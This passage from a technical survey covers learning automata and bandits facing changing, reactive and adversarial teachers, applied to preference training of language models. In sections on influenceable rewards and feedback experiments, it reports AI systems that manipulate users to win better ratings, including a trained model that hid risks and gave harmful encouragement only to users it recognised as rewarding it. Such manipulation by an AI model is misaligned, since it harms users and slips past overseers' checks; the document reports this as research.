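Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that every step equals its expected value. In a typical run, once p₂ is much smaller than the step size, the learner almost never tries action 2, and every reward for action 1 cuts p₂ by another 5%. After 1,000 trials, p₂ is usually far below one in a billion. After the swap, the teacher still rewards action 1 on 60% of trials, so p₂ keeps falling and the learner is locked in for all practical purposes. It is penalized on 20% of trials in one state and 40% in the other, which averages 30%,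 the same as random choice. The merely expedient reward-penalty rule averages about 27%.

A shrinking step size makes this worse. The proof of convergence relies on late replies having little influence, but after the teacher's preferences change, only the late replies are correct. With step 1/(n + 1), which guarantees the right choice when the teacher is stationary, a learner that has spent 1,000 trials in the first state needs about 650,000 more to get back to even odds.

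Narendra and Thathachar suggest two remedies for ε-optimal rules. The learner can reset its probabilities to equal values at regular intervals, if the designer knows roughly how often the teacher changes. It can also keep every probability above a minimum, so that it never stops trying any action. With a minimum of 5% and a = 0.01, a reward-inaction learner is penalized on about 21% of trials once it has adjusted, but it needs about 1,500 trials to return to even odds after the teacher's preferences swap. I estimate from the average path that this learner beats the reward-penalty rule only if the teacher's states last longer than about 5,000 trials.

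Tsetlin's learners with a fixed number of internal states face the same conflict. *VDHLA* (Nikhalat-Jahromi, Saghiri and Meybodi, 2023) describes the best-known version, in which each action has N states arranged by depth. A reward moves the learner one state deeper, a penalty moves it one state outward, and a penalty in the outermost state makes it switch to the other action. The next table shows how depth affects the learner with the same two-state teacher.

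| Depth N | Share of better action, no swaps | Average trials to leave the old action after a swap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 2.5 |
| 2 | 80% | 9 |
| 3 | 90% | 21 |
| 5 | 98% | 74 |
| 10 | 99.98% | 800 |

The last column assumes that the learner was in its deepest state at the time of the swap. Nikhalat-Jahromi and colleagues let a second automaton increase or reduce the depth during learning, so it doesn't have to be chosen in advance. In their simulations, this method earned more rewards than ordinary automata with both stationary and switching teachers.

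More recent work on reinforcement learning describes the conflict in terms of exploration. A learner with a stationary teacher can try inferior actions less and less often. *Natural Policy Gradient for Average Reward Non-Stationary RL* (2025) explains that a learner in a changing environment must keep exploring more aggressively, because an action that was inferior may now be the best one.

### Periodic teachers

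A regular cycle is easier to handle than random switching. Suppose a platform's weekday and weekend raters have different tastes. If the designer knows that the pattern repeats every seven days, they can assign a separate automaton to each day of the week. Each automaton then has a stationary teacher, so the usual guarantees apply, but it gets only a seventh of the feedback.

If the period is unknown but has a known upper limit, another automaton can learn it. Narendra and Viswanathan proposed a two-level system for this in 1972. The upper automaton picks a period, say six days, and six lower automata run for one cycle. Their average result is the feedback on that choice. If the true period were seven days, each of the six would run on every day of the week in turn and learn only the average preference, so a guess of six would score worse than a guess of seven. In simulations, the upper automaton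 converged to the true period.

### Detecting a change and starting again

A learner can also converge as if the teacher were stationary, then start again when the teacher changes. In *A Two-Level Approach to Learning in Nonstationary Environments* (1996), Lam and Mukhopadhyay combined an absolutely expedient rule with a Bayesian method that watches for changes and resets the rule's probabilities. In their simulations, the combination clearly outperformed the rule alone.

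A learner could detect a swap simply by counting penalties. Once it has settled on action 1, it receives on average about 20 penalties in 100 trials before a swap and about 40 after. If it resets whenever a block of 100 trials contains 33 or more penalties, it raises a false alarm in fewer than one block in 500 and detects a swap within one full block 94% of the time.

Such a detector has two weaknesses. If c changes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.2, 0.05), action 2 becomes the better one, but the penalties for action 1 stay the same, so the learner can notice the change only if it still tries action 2 occasionally. If c changes from (0.2, 0.4) to (0.4, 0.6), the detector signals a change although action 1 is still best, and the learner discards what it has learned. Comparing recent results for both actions avoids both errors but requires continued exploration.

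### How much a changing teacher costs

Researchers who study bandit problems, in which the learner sees only the reward of the action it chose, have worked out how much reward a learner loses when it has to track a changing best action. They measure this loss by dynamic regret, which compares the learner with the best action at each trial instead of the best fixed action. If the teacher spends equal time in its two states, a learner that always chooses action 1 has no regret compared with the best fixed action, but its dynamic regret grows by 0.1 per trial.

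No learner can keep up with arbitrary change, so the theorems assume a limit on the total change. *Efficient Restarts in Non-Stationary Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this the variation budget, the sum of all changes from one episode to the next. A swap between (0.2, 0.4) and (0.4, 0.2) changes each penalty probability by 0.2, so 50 swaps use a budget of 10 if only the largest change at each trial is counted.

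The typical rate follows from a short argument about restarts. Let the learner start afresh every τ trials, for T trials in total, with a variation budget of B. *Nonparametric Learning and Earning with One-Point Feedback under Nonstationarity* (2026) splits the regret in each block into two parts. One is the ordinary regret against the best fixed action in that block, which for a good method is about √τ. The other is the gap between that fixed action and the moving best action, which is at most 2τ times the variation within the block. Adding up all T/τ blocks gives about

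T/√τ + 2τB

Short blocks make the first term large because the learner keeps starting again, while long blocks make the second term large because the learner relies on old replies. The best block length is of order (T/B)^(2/3), which gives regret of order B^(1/3)·T^(2/3). With a million trials and a budget of 10, the learner restarts about every 855 trials and loses about 51,000 rewards, compared with about 1,000 if the teacher never changed.

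A learner can forget old replies without restarting by using a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent replies, or discounting, which multiplies the weight of every old reply by a factor γ below one at each step. The rates depend on the assumptions. For linear bandits, where the expected reward is a weighted sum of known features, *Towards More Efficient, Robust, Instance-adaptive, and Generalizable Sequential Decision making* (2025) gives B^(1/3)·T^(2/3) as the best earlier rate and improves on it when the rewards contain little randomness. *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) covers rewards whose expected value is a curved function of such a sum, as in the Bradley-Terry model. Of the earlier discounting methods it compares, one has a rate of T^(2/3) and another has the worse rate of T^(4/5). Over a million trials, ignoring constants,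 these rates give 10,000 and about 63,000.

These bounds all guarantee a vanishing loss per trial only if the budget grows more slowly than the number of trials, T. If the teacher keeps changing at a steady rate, the budget grows in proportion to T, and so does the bound. The learner can still do better than random choice, but the changes keep adding to its loss.

The budget is also a crude measure. If the learner knew when the 50 swaps happened, it could restart only then and would lose about 7,000 rewards instead of 51,000. Zhang, Imani and Lan (2026), in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates*, point out that smooth drift may be easy to follow while oscillation with the same total change is not. They add measures of how abruptly the rate of change varies and how close the best actions are to a tie. Learners that adjusted to these measures improved most when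 rewards oscillated or the best action often switched.

### Preference training that discounts old labels

Ordinary DPO gives a label from two years ago the same weight as one from yesterday. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, let the hidden scores of the Bradley-Terry model change over time and train the language model for the present. Their method, NS-DPO, multiplies the usual loss on each label by

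γ^(T − t − 1)

where t is the time step of the label and T is the present. With γ = 0.95, the newest labels have full weight, labels 14 steps older have about half, and labels 50 steps older have 8%.

Suppose the data cover 100 steps and every preference reverses at some point. The outdated labels then have the same effect as flipped labels, and their share of the total weight is the effective flip rate.

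| New preferences begin at step | Outdated weight, plain DPO | Outdated weight, γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 7% |
| 66 | 65% | 16% |
| 81 | 80% | 35% |

When the preferences reverse at step 81, plain DPO learns the old ones, because most of the labels reflect them. Discounting older labels brings the flip rate below one half, so the model learns the new preferences instead. But by a standard formula for weighted samples, the 100 steps of discounted labels carry only as much information as 39 steps of equally weighted ones, which wastes data if the preferences haven't changed.

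Son and colleagues prove a regret bound that compares the trained model's expected reward with that of the best model for the present. For d parameters, n labels and a variation budget B, it is of order

d · √B / n^(1/4)

apart from logarithmic factors. The theorem makes the same assumptions about linearity and varied reference answers as Chowdhury and colleagues' theorem on flipped labels. It also assumes that the developer knows B and that every time step has a similar number of labels. It sets γ to 1 − √(B/(dT)), so faster change means a shorter memory.

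With a fixed budget B, halving the bound takes sixteen times as many labels. If B grows with the data, the bound shrinks only when B grows more slowly than √n. When raters change at a steady pace, B grows too fast, and collecting labels over a longer period doesn't improve the guarantee. The bound also applies only to the moment of training, because the finished model stays the same while its users continue to change.

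In their main experiments, Son and colleagues trained the open model Llama-2-7b-chat on simulated drift. In one of them, a reward model labelled the early answers and a different one labelled the later answers, for 10,000 pairs in total. When the two reward models disagreed on most pairs and the switch came late, NS-DPO ranked test pairs correctly up to 20 percentage points more often than the methods that ignore time. It did about as well as plain DPO when the reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, and when the data had no drift.

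In another experiment, the answers to survey questions shifted gradually from those of Americans toward those of Germans, Japanese or Brazilians. NS-DPO ranked more than 60% of test pairs correctly, compared with about 55% for the methods that ignore time. Adding the time step to the prompt and training with plain DPO hardly helped.

The exact discount made little difference in a small artificial problem, where final accuracy was similar for every γ from 0.5 to 0.9. But in the experiments with a shift from helpfulness to safety, Son and colleagues calculated γ from the true date of the change, which a developer would not normally know. They also measured only how well the models ranked pairs of answers, not the quality of the answers the models wrote.

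Later work has mostly added methods rather than guarantees. *ARF-RLHF* (Zhang, 2025) trains a scorer on users' follow-up messages and keeps updating it, mixing in some older data to prevent forgetting. The scorer followed the changes in a simulation that introduced a new preference every 500 steps. The paper's proof concerns the method's consistency with standard training and does not address its regret when preferences drift.

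The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) points out that new preferences may conflict with old commitments that the developer wants to keep, such as safety rules. A single discount cannot solve this problem because it treats all labels of the same age alike. If γ is 0.95 per month, a two-year-old label about dangerous requests has lost 71% of its weight, and so has one about style. To address the conflict, the survey discusses giving safety constraints priority over newer preferences and storing different preferences for different contexts.

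### How much real raters change

There is little direct evidence about the paid raters who label training data, and the best measurements come from volunteers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyses 1.26 million votes from Chatbot Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. Voters there can choose the better of two answers, declare a tie or say that both are bad. The paper uses only models whose versions never changed, so any trend in the votes on the same pair of models had to come from the voters, their prompts or the platform.

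For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. Among votes from the same network address, which roughly identifies a voter, the share rose by 1.90 points a month. Voters who arrived later were also harsher from their first vote. The rise persisted after adjustments for the language, topic and difficulty of the prompts and for changes to the website, although the data didn't include the text of the prompts.

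The ranking of the models was much steadier. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that chose a winner showed no trend, and it is unlikely to have changed by more than about two points over the period. In 2023, when there were few votes, it had fallen by up to nine points. So at least in 2024, the voters mostly resembled the teacher whose mood worsens but whose favourite stays the same, and reward-inaction keeps its guarantee with such a teacher.

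Such drift does little harm to preference labels. GRPO is also safe from it if one grader scores the whole group at once, because an equal drop in all the scores cancels out. Pooled ratings of single answers are more vulnerable. Suppose raters accept 80% of an old model's answers one year and 70% of a new model's answers the next. The new model looks worse, but if stricter standards have lowered acceptance rates by 20 points, the old model would now get only 60%. Chen and colleagues found that other unchanged models can serve as a reference. Subtracting the trend in votes on those models reduced the average monthly rise for each model from 1.40 points to 0.19.

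Smaller studies show changes over hours and days. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a worker who labelled images almost perfectly for about 120 trials and then got sharply worse. The researchers picked this worker and two others from 2,571 because their accuracy changed, so the example doesn't show how common such lapses are. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), one of two annotators labelled 5.6% of sentences from research papers as annoying in one batch and 10.0% in a batch from another day. The rate was flat within each batch.

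Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three people label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, agreement was 0.98 for tweets they labelled within a minute of each other and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. Drift could explain the gap, but near-perfect agreement within a minute could also mean they worked together. The evidence that people tire when comparing model answers is even weaker. *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that quality fell by 0.08 per hour, in a group of only five people.

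Fatigue or distress would matter most if it affected many raters in the same way. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that averaging doesn't remove a shared shift in ratings and that checking whether raters agree won't reveal it. They offer this as a hypothesis to test, and note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation rather than comparing answers.

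Changes in the raters' instructions are easier to manage, because the developer knows when they happen. New guidelines may suddenly reverse some preferences, and the developer can then discard or relabel the affected pairs instead of giving less weight to all older data. None of these studies measures how much such revisions change the labels.

People also change their minds about moral questions, though much of the apparent change may be noise. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked 404 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, in three to five sessions over up to two weeks. On average, people changed their answer to a repeated question 6% to 20% of the time, and more often when the choice was hard. Models fitted to the same person's answers in different sessions agreed slightly less as the time between sessions grew (correlation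 −0.12). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examined cases in which a person had given different scores to identical chatbot answers, and attributed only one (2%) to a real preference that had not yet settled.

The right response depends on why the preferences changed. Some participants in the kidney study relied on fewer factors in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues point out that these participants may have worked out what mattered to them, or may have been tired. A developer should give more weight to the later answers in the first case, as NS-DPO does, and to the earlier answers in the second. The choices alone don't show which explanation is right, so the researchers recommend also asking people for their reasons.

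## A teacher who reacts to the learner

The teachers in the last section changed independently of the learner, but some teachers change in response to what the learner does. For example, a road gets slower as more drivers choose it, and a person who reads the same style of answer every day may come to prefer it. The penalty probabilities then depend on the learner's choice probabilities. The outcome depends mostly on whether an action gets worse or better with use.

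### Routes that get worse with use

The theory's first example was the telephone network. When a call reaches an exchange, an automaton picks an outgoing route, and a blocked call counts as a penalty. *Application of Learning Automata to Telephone Traffic Routing and Control* (Narendra, Wright and Mason, 1977) compared such automata with the fixed routing rules then in use. In simulations, the automata blocked significantly fewer calls under certain overloads, provided the network had spare capacity elsewhere.

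But a route that works well attracts more calls, which fill it up. Narendra and Thathachar (1980), in *On the Behavior of a Learning Automaton in a Changing Environment*, therefore introduced two models in which the penalty probabilities respond to the learner's actions. No single action is best in these models, and the learner has to keep using all its actions. In a preliminary analysis, the two researchers found that a linear automaton tends to equalise the penalty probabilities.

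Srikantakumar and Narendra studied a similar teacher in 1982, and Baba lists their three conditions. Each action's penalty probability is a continuous function of the learner's choice probabilities, rises when the learner chooses that action more often, and depends much more on how often the learner chooses that action than on how often it chooses any other.

Suppose there are two routes, with

c₁ = 0.2 + 0.4p₁ and c₂ = 0.4 + 0.4p₂

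Route 1 blocks 20% of calls when it is almost unused and 60% when it carries all the traffic. The expected step of the reward-inaction rule, a·p₁p₂(c₂ − c₁), becomes a·p₁p₂(0.6 − 0.8p₁). This is positive when p₁ is below 0.75 and negative when it is above, so p₁ tends toward 0.75, where both routes block half their calls. The expected step of the reward-penalty rule, a(p₂c₂ − p₁c₁), becomes a(0.8 − 1.4p₁), so p₁ tends toward 0.57, where both routes block the same number of calls.

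| | p₁ | c₁ | c₂ | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Reward-penalty | 0.57 | 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.490 |
| Random choice | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.500 |
| Best possible split | 0.625 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.4875 |

With a stationary teacher, reward-inaction was the better rule. Here it does no better than random choice, and the merely expedient reward-penalty rule comes close to the best possible split. Equalizing the penalties does not minimize the average penalty, because each extra call also raises the penalty for the other calls on its route. At p₁ = 0.75, moving a few calls to route 2 leaves their own penalty unchanged, but it lowers the penalty for the 75% of traffic on route 1 and raises it for only the 25% on route 2.

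The balance at 0.75 is also temporary. Under reward-inaction with a fixed step, always choosing the same route is still an absorbing state, and every run eventually reaches such a state. With a small step this takes an extremely long time, because the drift pushes the learner away from both extremes.

### A network with memory

Queues take time to build up and clear, so a route's current delay depends on past traffic as well as present traffic. Vasilakos (1990), in *On the Behaviour of Learning Algorithms in a Changing Environment*, modelled this for data networks, where the penalty is the delay of a packet, scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

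cᵢ(n + 1) = k·cᵢ(n) + (1 − k)·Φᵢ(pᵢ(n))

Here Φᵢ is the delay that route i would reach if its share of the traffic stayed at pᵢ, and k measures memory. With k = 0, the teacher reacts at once. With k = 0.95, which matched the simulated network well, the teacher takes about 14 trials to make half of the adjustment.

Vasilakos proved that the reward-penalty learner reaches the same long-run distribution from any starting point if the step size a is small enough. With two routes, a must be below 1 − k, and the steepest slope of Φ must be less than

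(1 − a − k)² / (4a(1 − k))

If the slope is 1, the condition requires a step below about 0.17 for a teacher without memory and below about 0.009 for one with k = 0.95. A learner that moves too fast reacts to delays that its earlier choices caused. The condition is stricter than necessary, since the learner still behaved as predicted in the simulations with a = 0.02.

The next table shows results from a simulated network of four nodes. The shortest queue rule sends every packet down the path with the shorter queue.

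| Routing rule | Delay, path 1 | Delay, path 2 | Delay × share, path 1 | Delay × share, path 2 | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-inaction | 1.005 | 1.027 | 0.421 | 0.592 | 1.013 |
| Reward-penalty | 1.137 | 1.063 | 0.545 | 0.552 | 1.097 |
| Random | 1.221 | 1.209 | 0.610 | 0.604 | 1.215 |
| Shortest queue | 0.993 | 1.008 | – | – | 1.005 |

As the theory predicts, reward-inaction nearly equalised the delays, and reward-penalty nearly equalised the product of delay and traffic share. The reward-penalty learner split the traffic about as evenly as random routing did but had shorter delays, so its advantage probably came from responding to temporary queues.

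The shortest-queue rule gave the lowest average delay when its queue readings were fresh. Vasilakos then measured the queues once a second instead of every 0.02 seconds and added a lag before the readings arrived. This raised the average delay from 1.005 to 1.521 under the shortest-queue rule, but only from 1.097 to 1.184 under reward-penalty. Random routing ignores the readings, so its delay should have stayed near 1.215, and the shortest-queue rule had therefore become worse than random routing. A likely reason is that the rule sends all packets to whichever queue was shorter at the last reading and overloads that path before the next reading arrives. A learner that changes each path's share of the traffic gradually avoids this.

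### A teacher who comes to like what it sees

Now suppose that each action gets better with use:

c₁ = 0.5 − 0.3p₁ and c₂ = 0.4 − 0.3p₂

The teacher might be a group of users who get used to whichever style of answer they see most. They penalise the learner 20% of the time if it always chooses action 1 but only 10% if it always chooses action 2, so action 2 gives the better long-run result.

The expected step of reward-inaction is a·p₁p₂(0.6p₁ − 0.4), which is zero at p₁ = 2/3. This point is unstable, because the learner drifts toward action 1 when p₁ is above it and toward action 2 when below. By a standard approximation, a learner with a = 0.01 ends on action 1 in about 1.5% of runs that start at p₁ = 0.5 and about 96% of runs that start at p₁ = 0.8.

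With a stationary teacher, a smaller step made the learner less likely to end on the wrong action. Here it makes the outcome depend even more on the starting point, so a learner that starts at 0.8 is more likely to miss the better result. Continued exploration doesn't help much either. At p₁ = 0.95, the teacher penalises action 1 on 21.5% of its trials and action 2 on 38.5%, so occasional tests of action 2 confirm that action 1 is better. To find the better result, the learner would have to choose action 2 more than a third of the time for a while, and its average penalty would rise from 0.2 to about 0.3 before falling to 0.1.

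In this case, the reward-penalty rule moves toward p₁ = 1/3 from any starting point, but its average penalty there is 0.267, which is worse than either outcome that reward-inaction can reach.

Convergence therefore no longer shows that the learner has found the best action. A developer would see a settled learner, low penalties and worse results for every alternative whether or not the learner had found that action.

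### Whose preferences should count

Calling action 2 better assumes that the teacher's later preferences are the right standard. Suppose the learner starts at p₁ = 0.9. The users then penalise action 1 at a rate of 0.23 and action 2 at a rate of 0.37, so by their current preferences the learner should stay with action 1. They would prefer action 2 only after the learner had changed their preferences.

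*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem by adding a person's "cognitive state" to the standard model of reinforcement learning. This state includes the person's preferences, beliefs and emotions. It determines how the person scores each action, and the system's actions can change it.

In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob doesn't want this and scores the first exposure at −100. But it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each further exposure at +100. If leaving him alone is worth 0, showing him the theories gives a higher total from the third step onward. A system that maximises the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist whenever it plans at least three steps ahead.

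Using Bob's original preferences throughout would prevent this, but it can fail in other ways. If Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the developer learned his preferences, the system would keep him one, even if he later began to change his mind. Retraining the reward model may not help, because Bob would express the same preference again. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. A system that follows his original ambition would make him a poet and keep him unhappy.

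Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to the question of which preferences a system should serve.

| Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|
| Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those the person has at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to being influenced |
| Those the person had at the start | Resists changes of mind and can leave people unhappy |
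| Those the person would have had without the system | Gives up on helping people improve their views, and can still cause unwanted influence |
| Those at each moment, if the system leaves their development unchanged | Often permits nothing but inaction |
| Those at the present moment, ignoring the future | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and limits what the system can do |
| One set chosen as correct | Someone has to choose it, and serving it can still change the person |
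| Every set the person could come to have, none of which may fare worse than under inaction | Often permits nothing but inaction |

They argue that ordinary training on human preferences most resembles the second answer, because raters judge a response after reading it, when it has already influenced them. Since only that judgment counts, the model has an incentive to win raters over by any available means.

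Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the developer knows how each action changes the person. This assumption strengthens their conclusion, because the answers still disagree even with perfect knowledge. They also point out that influence is sometimes the purpose of a system, as in teaching or therapy. With a different story around Bob's numbers, the same influence can look desirable, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether it is.

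Shortening the planning horizon is only a partial solution. Carroll and colleagues study a simple class of cases in which the change to the person is permanent. They prove that influence becomes optimal once the horizon is long enough, if the changed person gives higher average scores than the system could ever earn from the unchanged one. But some harmful influence appears only when the horizon is short. Clickbait, for example, wins attention immediately but loses trust later, so a system that looks further ahead would avoid it.

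### Experiments with feedback the model can change

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what happens when training rewards such influence. They repeatedly retrained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, a user asks the chatbot whether to try something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If the user goes ahead, they enjoy it and rate the rest of the conversation more highly, so the model's advice affects how the user, who is its teacher, will rate it.

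The model learned to leave out the negative consequences, and users took the harmful action much more often. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic for every user to respond this way. But in a separate therapy setting, they varied the share of users who reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did so, the model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and gave harmful encouragement only to them. Average ratings or a random sample of conversations could easily miss such behaviour.

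Both remedies helped only partly. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the model's scores on safety tests but reduced the harmful behaviour only a little. Using another language model to remove problematic conversations from that data worked better, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. These results all come from simulated users, so they show what training can teach a model to do, but not how often real people would reward that behaviour.

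There is now some evidence on how people react. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 American adults to advise people facing real dilemmas. Before writing their advice on one of the dilemmas, some participants discussed it for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The models were told not to recommend an action or promote any values. A control group read a fixed AI-written text about the same dilemma.

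Compared with the control group, participants who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, such as achievement, relative to social ones. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next task, which involved no AI, the difference had shrunk to nearly zero. Participants' favourability ratings of the model did not predict how much they had shifted.

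In the routing model's terms, these participants had a short memory, so the effect of one conversation would not build up. This makes lasting change less of a concern, but the effect could still affect training data, because raters often label an answer immediately after reading it, when any such effect would be strongest. Some effects also last longer. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which five minutes with a chatbot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while a neutral chat had no effect.

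None of these experiments runs the full feedback loop with real people, which would mean training a model on the labels of people it had influenced, letting them use the new model, and measuring their preferences again.

### What retraining converges to

Developers who train a model in several rounds can collect new labels on its latest answers and retrain the reward model on those labels. This keeps the reward model accurate on the kinds of answer the model now writes, which older labels may not cover. But if the model has changed its raters' preferences, the new labels will reflect that change. Testing the reward model on held-out labels won't reveal this, because those labels come from the same raters at the same time. A developer could instead compare the new labels with labels from people who have rarely used the model.

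*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies loops of this kind. It calls a prediction performative if the prediction affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. A model is stable if no other model would better fit the data that its use produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. A model is optimal if it has the lowest error when each model is judged on the data that its own use would produce.

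Suppose a system predicts what share of a group will like a kind of film. Without the prediction's influence, 60% would, but each percentage point the system predicts above 50% raises the true share by 0.3 points. A second group is the mirror image, starting at 40%. If the developer starts with a prediction of 50% for the first group and keeps retraining, the prediction rises to 60%, 63%, then 63.9%, and settles at 64.3%, where it exactly matches the true share. This is the stable solution in a coin-toss example from Perdomo and colleagues.

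The optimal solution is to predict 75%, although only 67.5% of the group will then like the films. This lowers the average squared error from 0.230 to 0.225, because the exaggeration makes people's tastes more uniform and easier to predict. "Optimal" here counts the error reduction that comes from changing people's tastes, so a developer who wants to avoid influencing people might well prefer the stable solution.

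Retraining does not always settle. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it converges to a unique stable model if

ε < γ/β

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, β how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ how sharply the loss must curve around its minimum. Each round multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most εβ/γ, which is 0.3 in the film example. If any of the conditions fails, retraining can go on forever without settling. In one case, the outcome is 1 whenever the model predicts less than one half and 0 otherwise, so retraining gives 0, 1, 0, 1 without end, and no single model is stable.

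The condition is hard to apply to language models, because the loss of a neural network does not have this simple curvature in its weights. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids part of the problem by assuming that people respond to a model's predictions, not to its weights. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (Khorsandi, Gupta and Mofakhami, 2024) shows that including data from earlier rounds in retraining reaches a stable model in a broader class of problems, and often faster. Old labels are mostly a hindrance when raters change for their own reasons, but if the model has changed the raters, the labels also record what they wanted before.

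*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) removes all conditions on people's responses by allowing a mixture of models. The developer saves the model from every round and picks one at random for each use. If the training method's total regret over T rounds is R, no single model could do better than the mixture by more than R/T on the data the mixture produces. If regret grows like √T, this margin is about 0.01 after 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants. In the case with no stable model, a learner that takes small steps hovers around one half, and its models form a stable mixture.

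This is a strong guarantee that the loop won't run away, but it only weakly constrains where the loop settles. Regret compares the learner with alternatives on the data the learner produced. The automaton that settled on action 1 at a penalty of 0.2 has no regret in this sense, because its teacher would by then have penalised action 2 on 40% of trials. The identical automaton that settled on action 2 has no regret either, although its penalty is only 0.1.

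The guarantee is weaker still when the model's actions affect what happens next, as in a conversation of several turns. Mandal (2026), in *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning*, proves that a mixture can always become locally stable, meaning roughly that no small change of strategy would improve it. But in some cases, every mixture does worse than some quite different strategy by at least a fixed amount, even in the situations the mixture creates. This happens because the different strategy would reach states that the learner rarely visits. Training can come close to ruling this out if the learner's strategy has only a limited effect on how one state leads to another, though a gap may remain that more training can't remove.

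Less is known about a reward that changes while the model is still learning from it. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews twelve families of methods that adapt the reward during training, including learning from human preferences. The established guarantees cover fixed additions to the reward, but it is not yet known how fast a reward can change before the learner becomes unstable.

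### When people and models learn from each other

Later models also learn from what people write, and earlier models may have shaped those people. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) distinguishes this from model collapse, in which models lose information by training directly on text that other models wrote. Removing such text from the training data would prevent model collapse, but it would not undo any influence earlier models had on people.

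In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) worked out when this loop can lock a false belief in place. In their model, N − 1 people and one AI estimate the same unknown number. Everyone keeps making new, noisy measurements. The AI also learns from each person's belief with weight λ₁, and each person learns from the AI's belief with weight λ₂. People treat the AI as an independent source, but its belief is partly based on theirs, so they count their own evidence more than once.

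Each round trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the weight of old evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. After 50 round trips, evidence has about 0.5% of its original weight if this number is 0.9, but 117 times its original weight if the number is 1.1. In the second case, the earliest measurements always outweigh the newer ones, and the group becomes certain of whatever error they contained. Qiu and colleagues prove that beliefs converge to the truth if and only if the number is at most 1.

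With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 cross this threshold, which the researchers call a relatively weak condition. But this assumes the AI adds up everyone's evidence as if it were independent. If the AI averages people's beliefs instead, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the condition becomes λ₂ > 1, so people would have to trust the AI more than their own evidence.

In simulations, Qiu and colleagues had 100 copies of a language model play people who consult an authority on a controversial question. The authority, played by the same model, drew its views from the group. The group's views converged, and in one case two opposing camps had reached a narrow consensus after 200 rounds. But the researchers had told the copies how much to trust the authority, so the simulations don't show how much real people would defer.

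They also studied real conversations with GPT models. The variety of ideas in users' messages dropped suddenly after the release of some new versions and stayed lower, as the hypothesis predicts. In other cases variety increased over time, possibly because people found more uses for the models. A new version can change who uses a model and for what, so the drops are only indirect evidence that users' beliefs narrowed.

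## A teacher who tries to mislead

Some teachers set out to fool the learner, unlike those in the last section, who only changed in response to it. A business may post fake reviews of a competitor, and a rater may mislabel answers to push a language model toward their own political views. Theorists model such a teacher as an opponent who chooses the feedback that hurts the learner most.

Settling on one action is dangerous against an opponent. Suppose the opponent always rewards action 1 and never action 2 for the first 1,000 trials, then swaps the payoffs. By the time of the swap, a reward-inaction learner with a = 0.1 chooses action 1 practically every time. Action 1 now brings only penalties, which the rule ignores, so the learner's probabilities never change again. Over a million trials it earns about 1,000 rewards, while always choosing action 2 would have earned 999,000.

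Dynamic regret compares the learner with the best action at each trial. The learner cannot reliably match that benchmark, because the opponent can change the best action at will. The usual standard is therefore regret against the best fixed action, which is how far the learner's total reward falls short of that of the best single action. In the example, this regret is about 998,000. A good learner's regret grows more slowly than the number of trials T, so its regret per trial shrinks toward zero.

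A learner facing an opponent who sets the rewards has to choose its actions at random. If its next choice were predictable, the opponent could give that action no reward and every other action a full reward. Over T trials the learner would earn nothing, while with two actions, playing the better one throughout would earn at least T/2. For this reason, *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (2012) considers only randomised learners in this setting. In the standard version, which *Fast EXP3 Algorithms* (2025) sets out, the opponent may know the learner's rule but must fix the rewards for each trial before the learner draws its action.

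### Exp3

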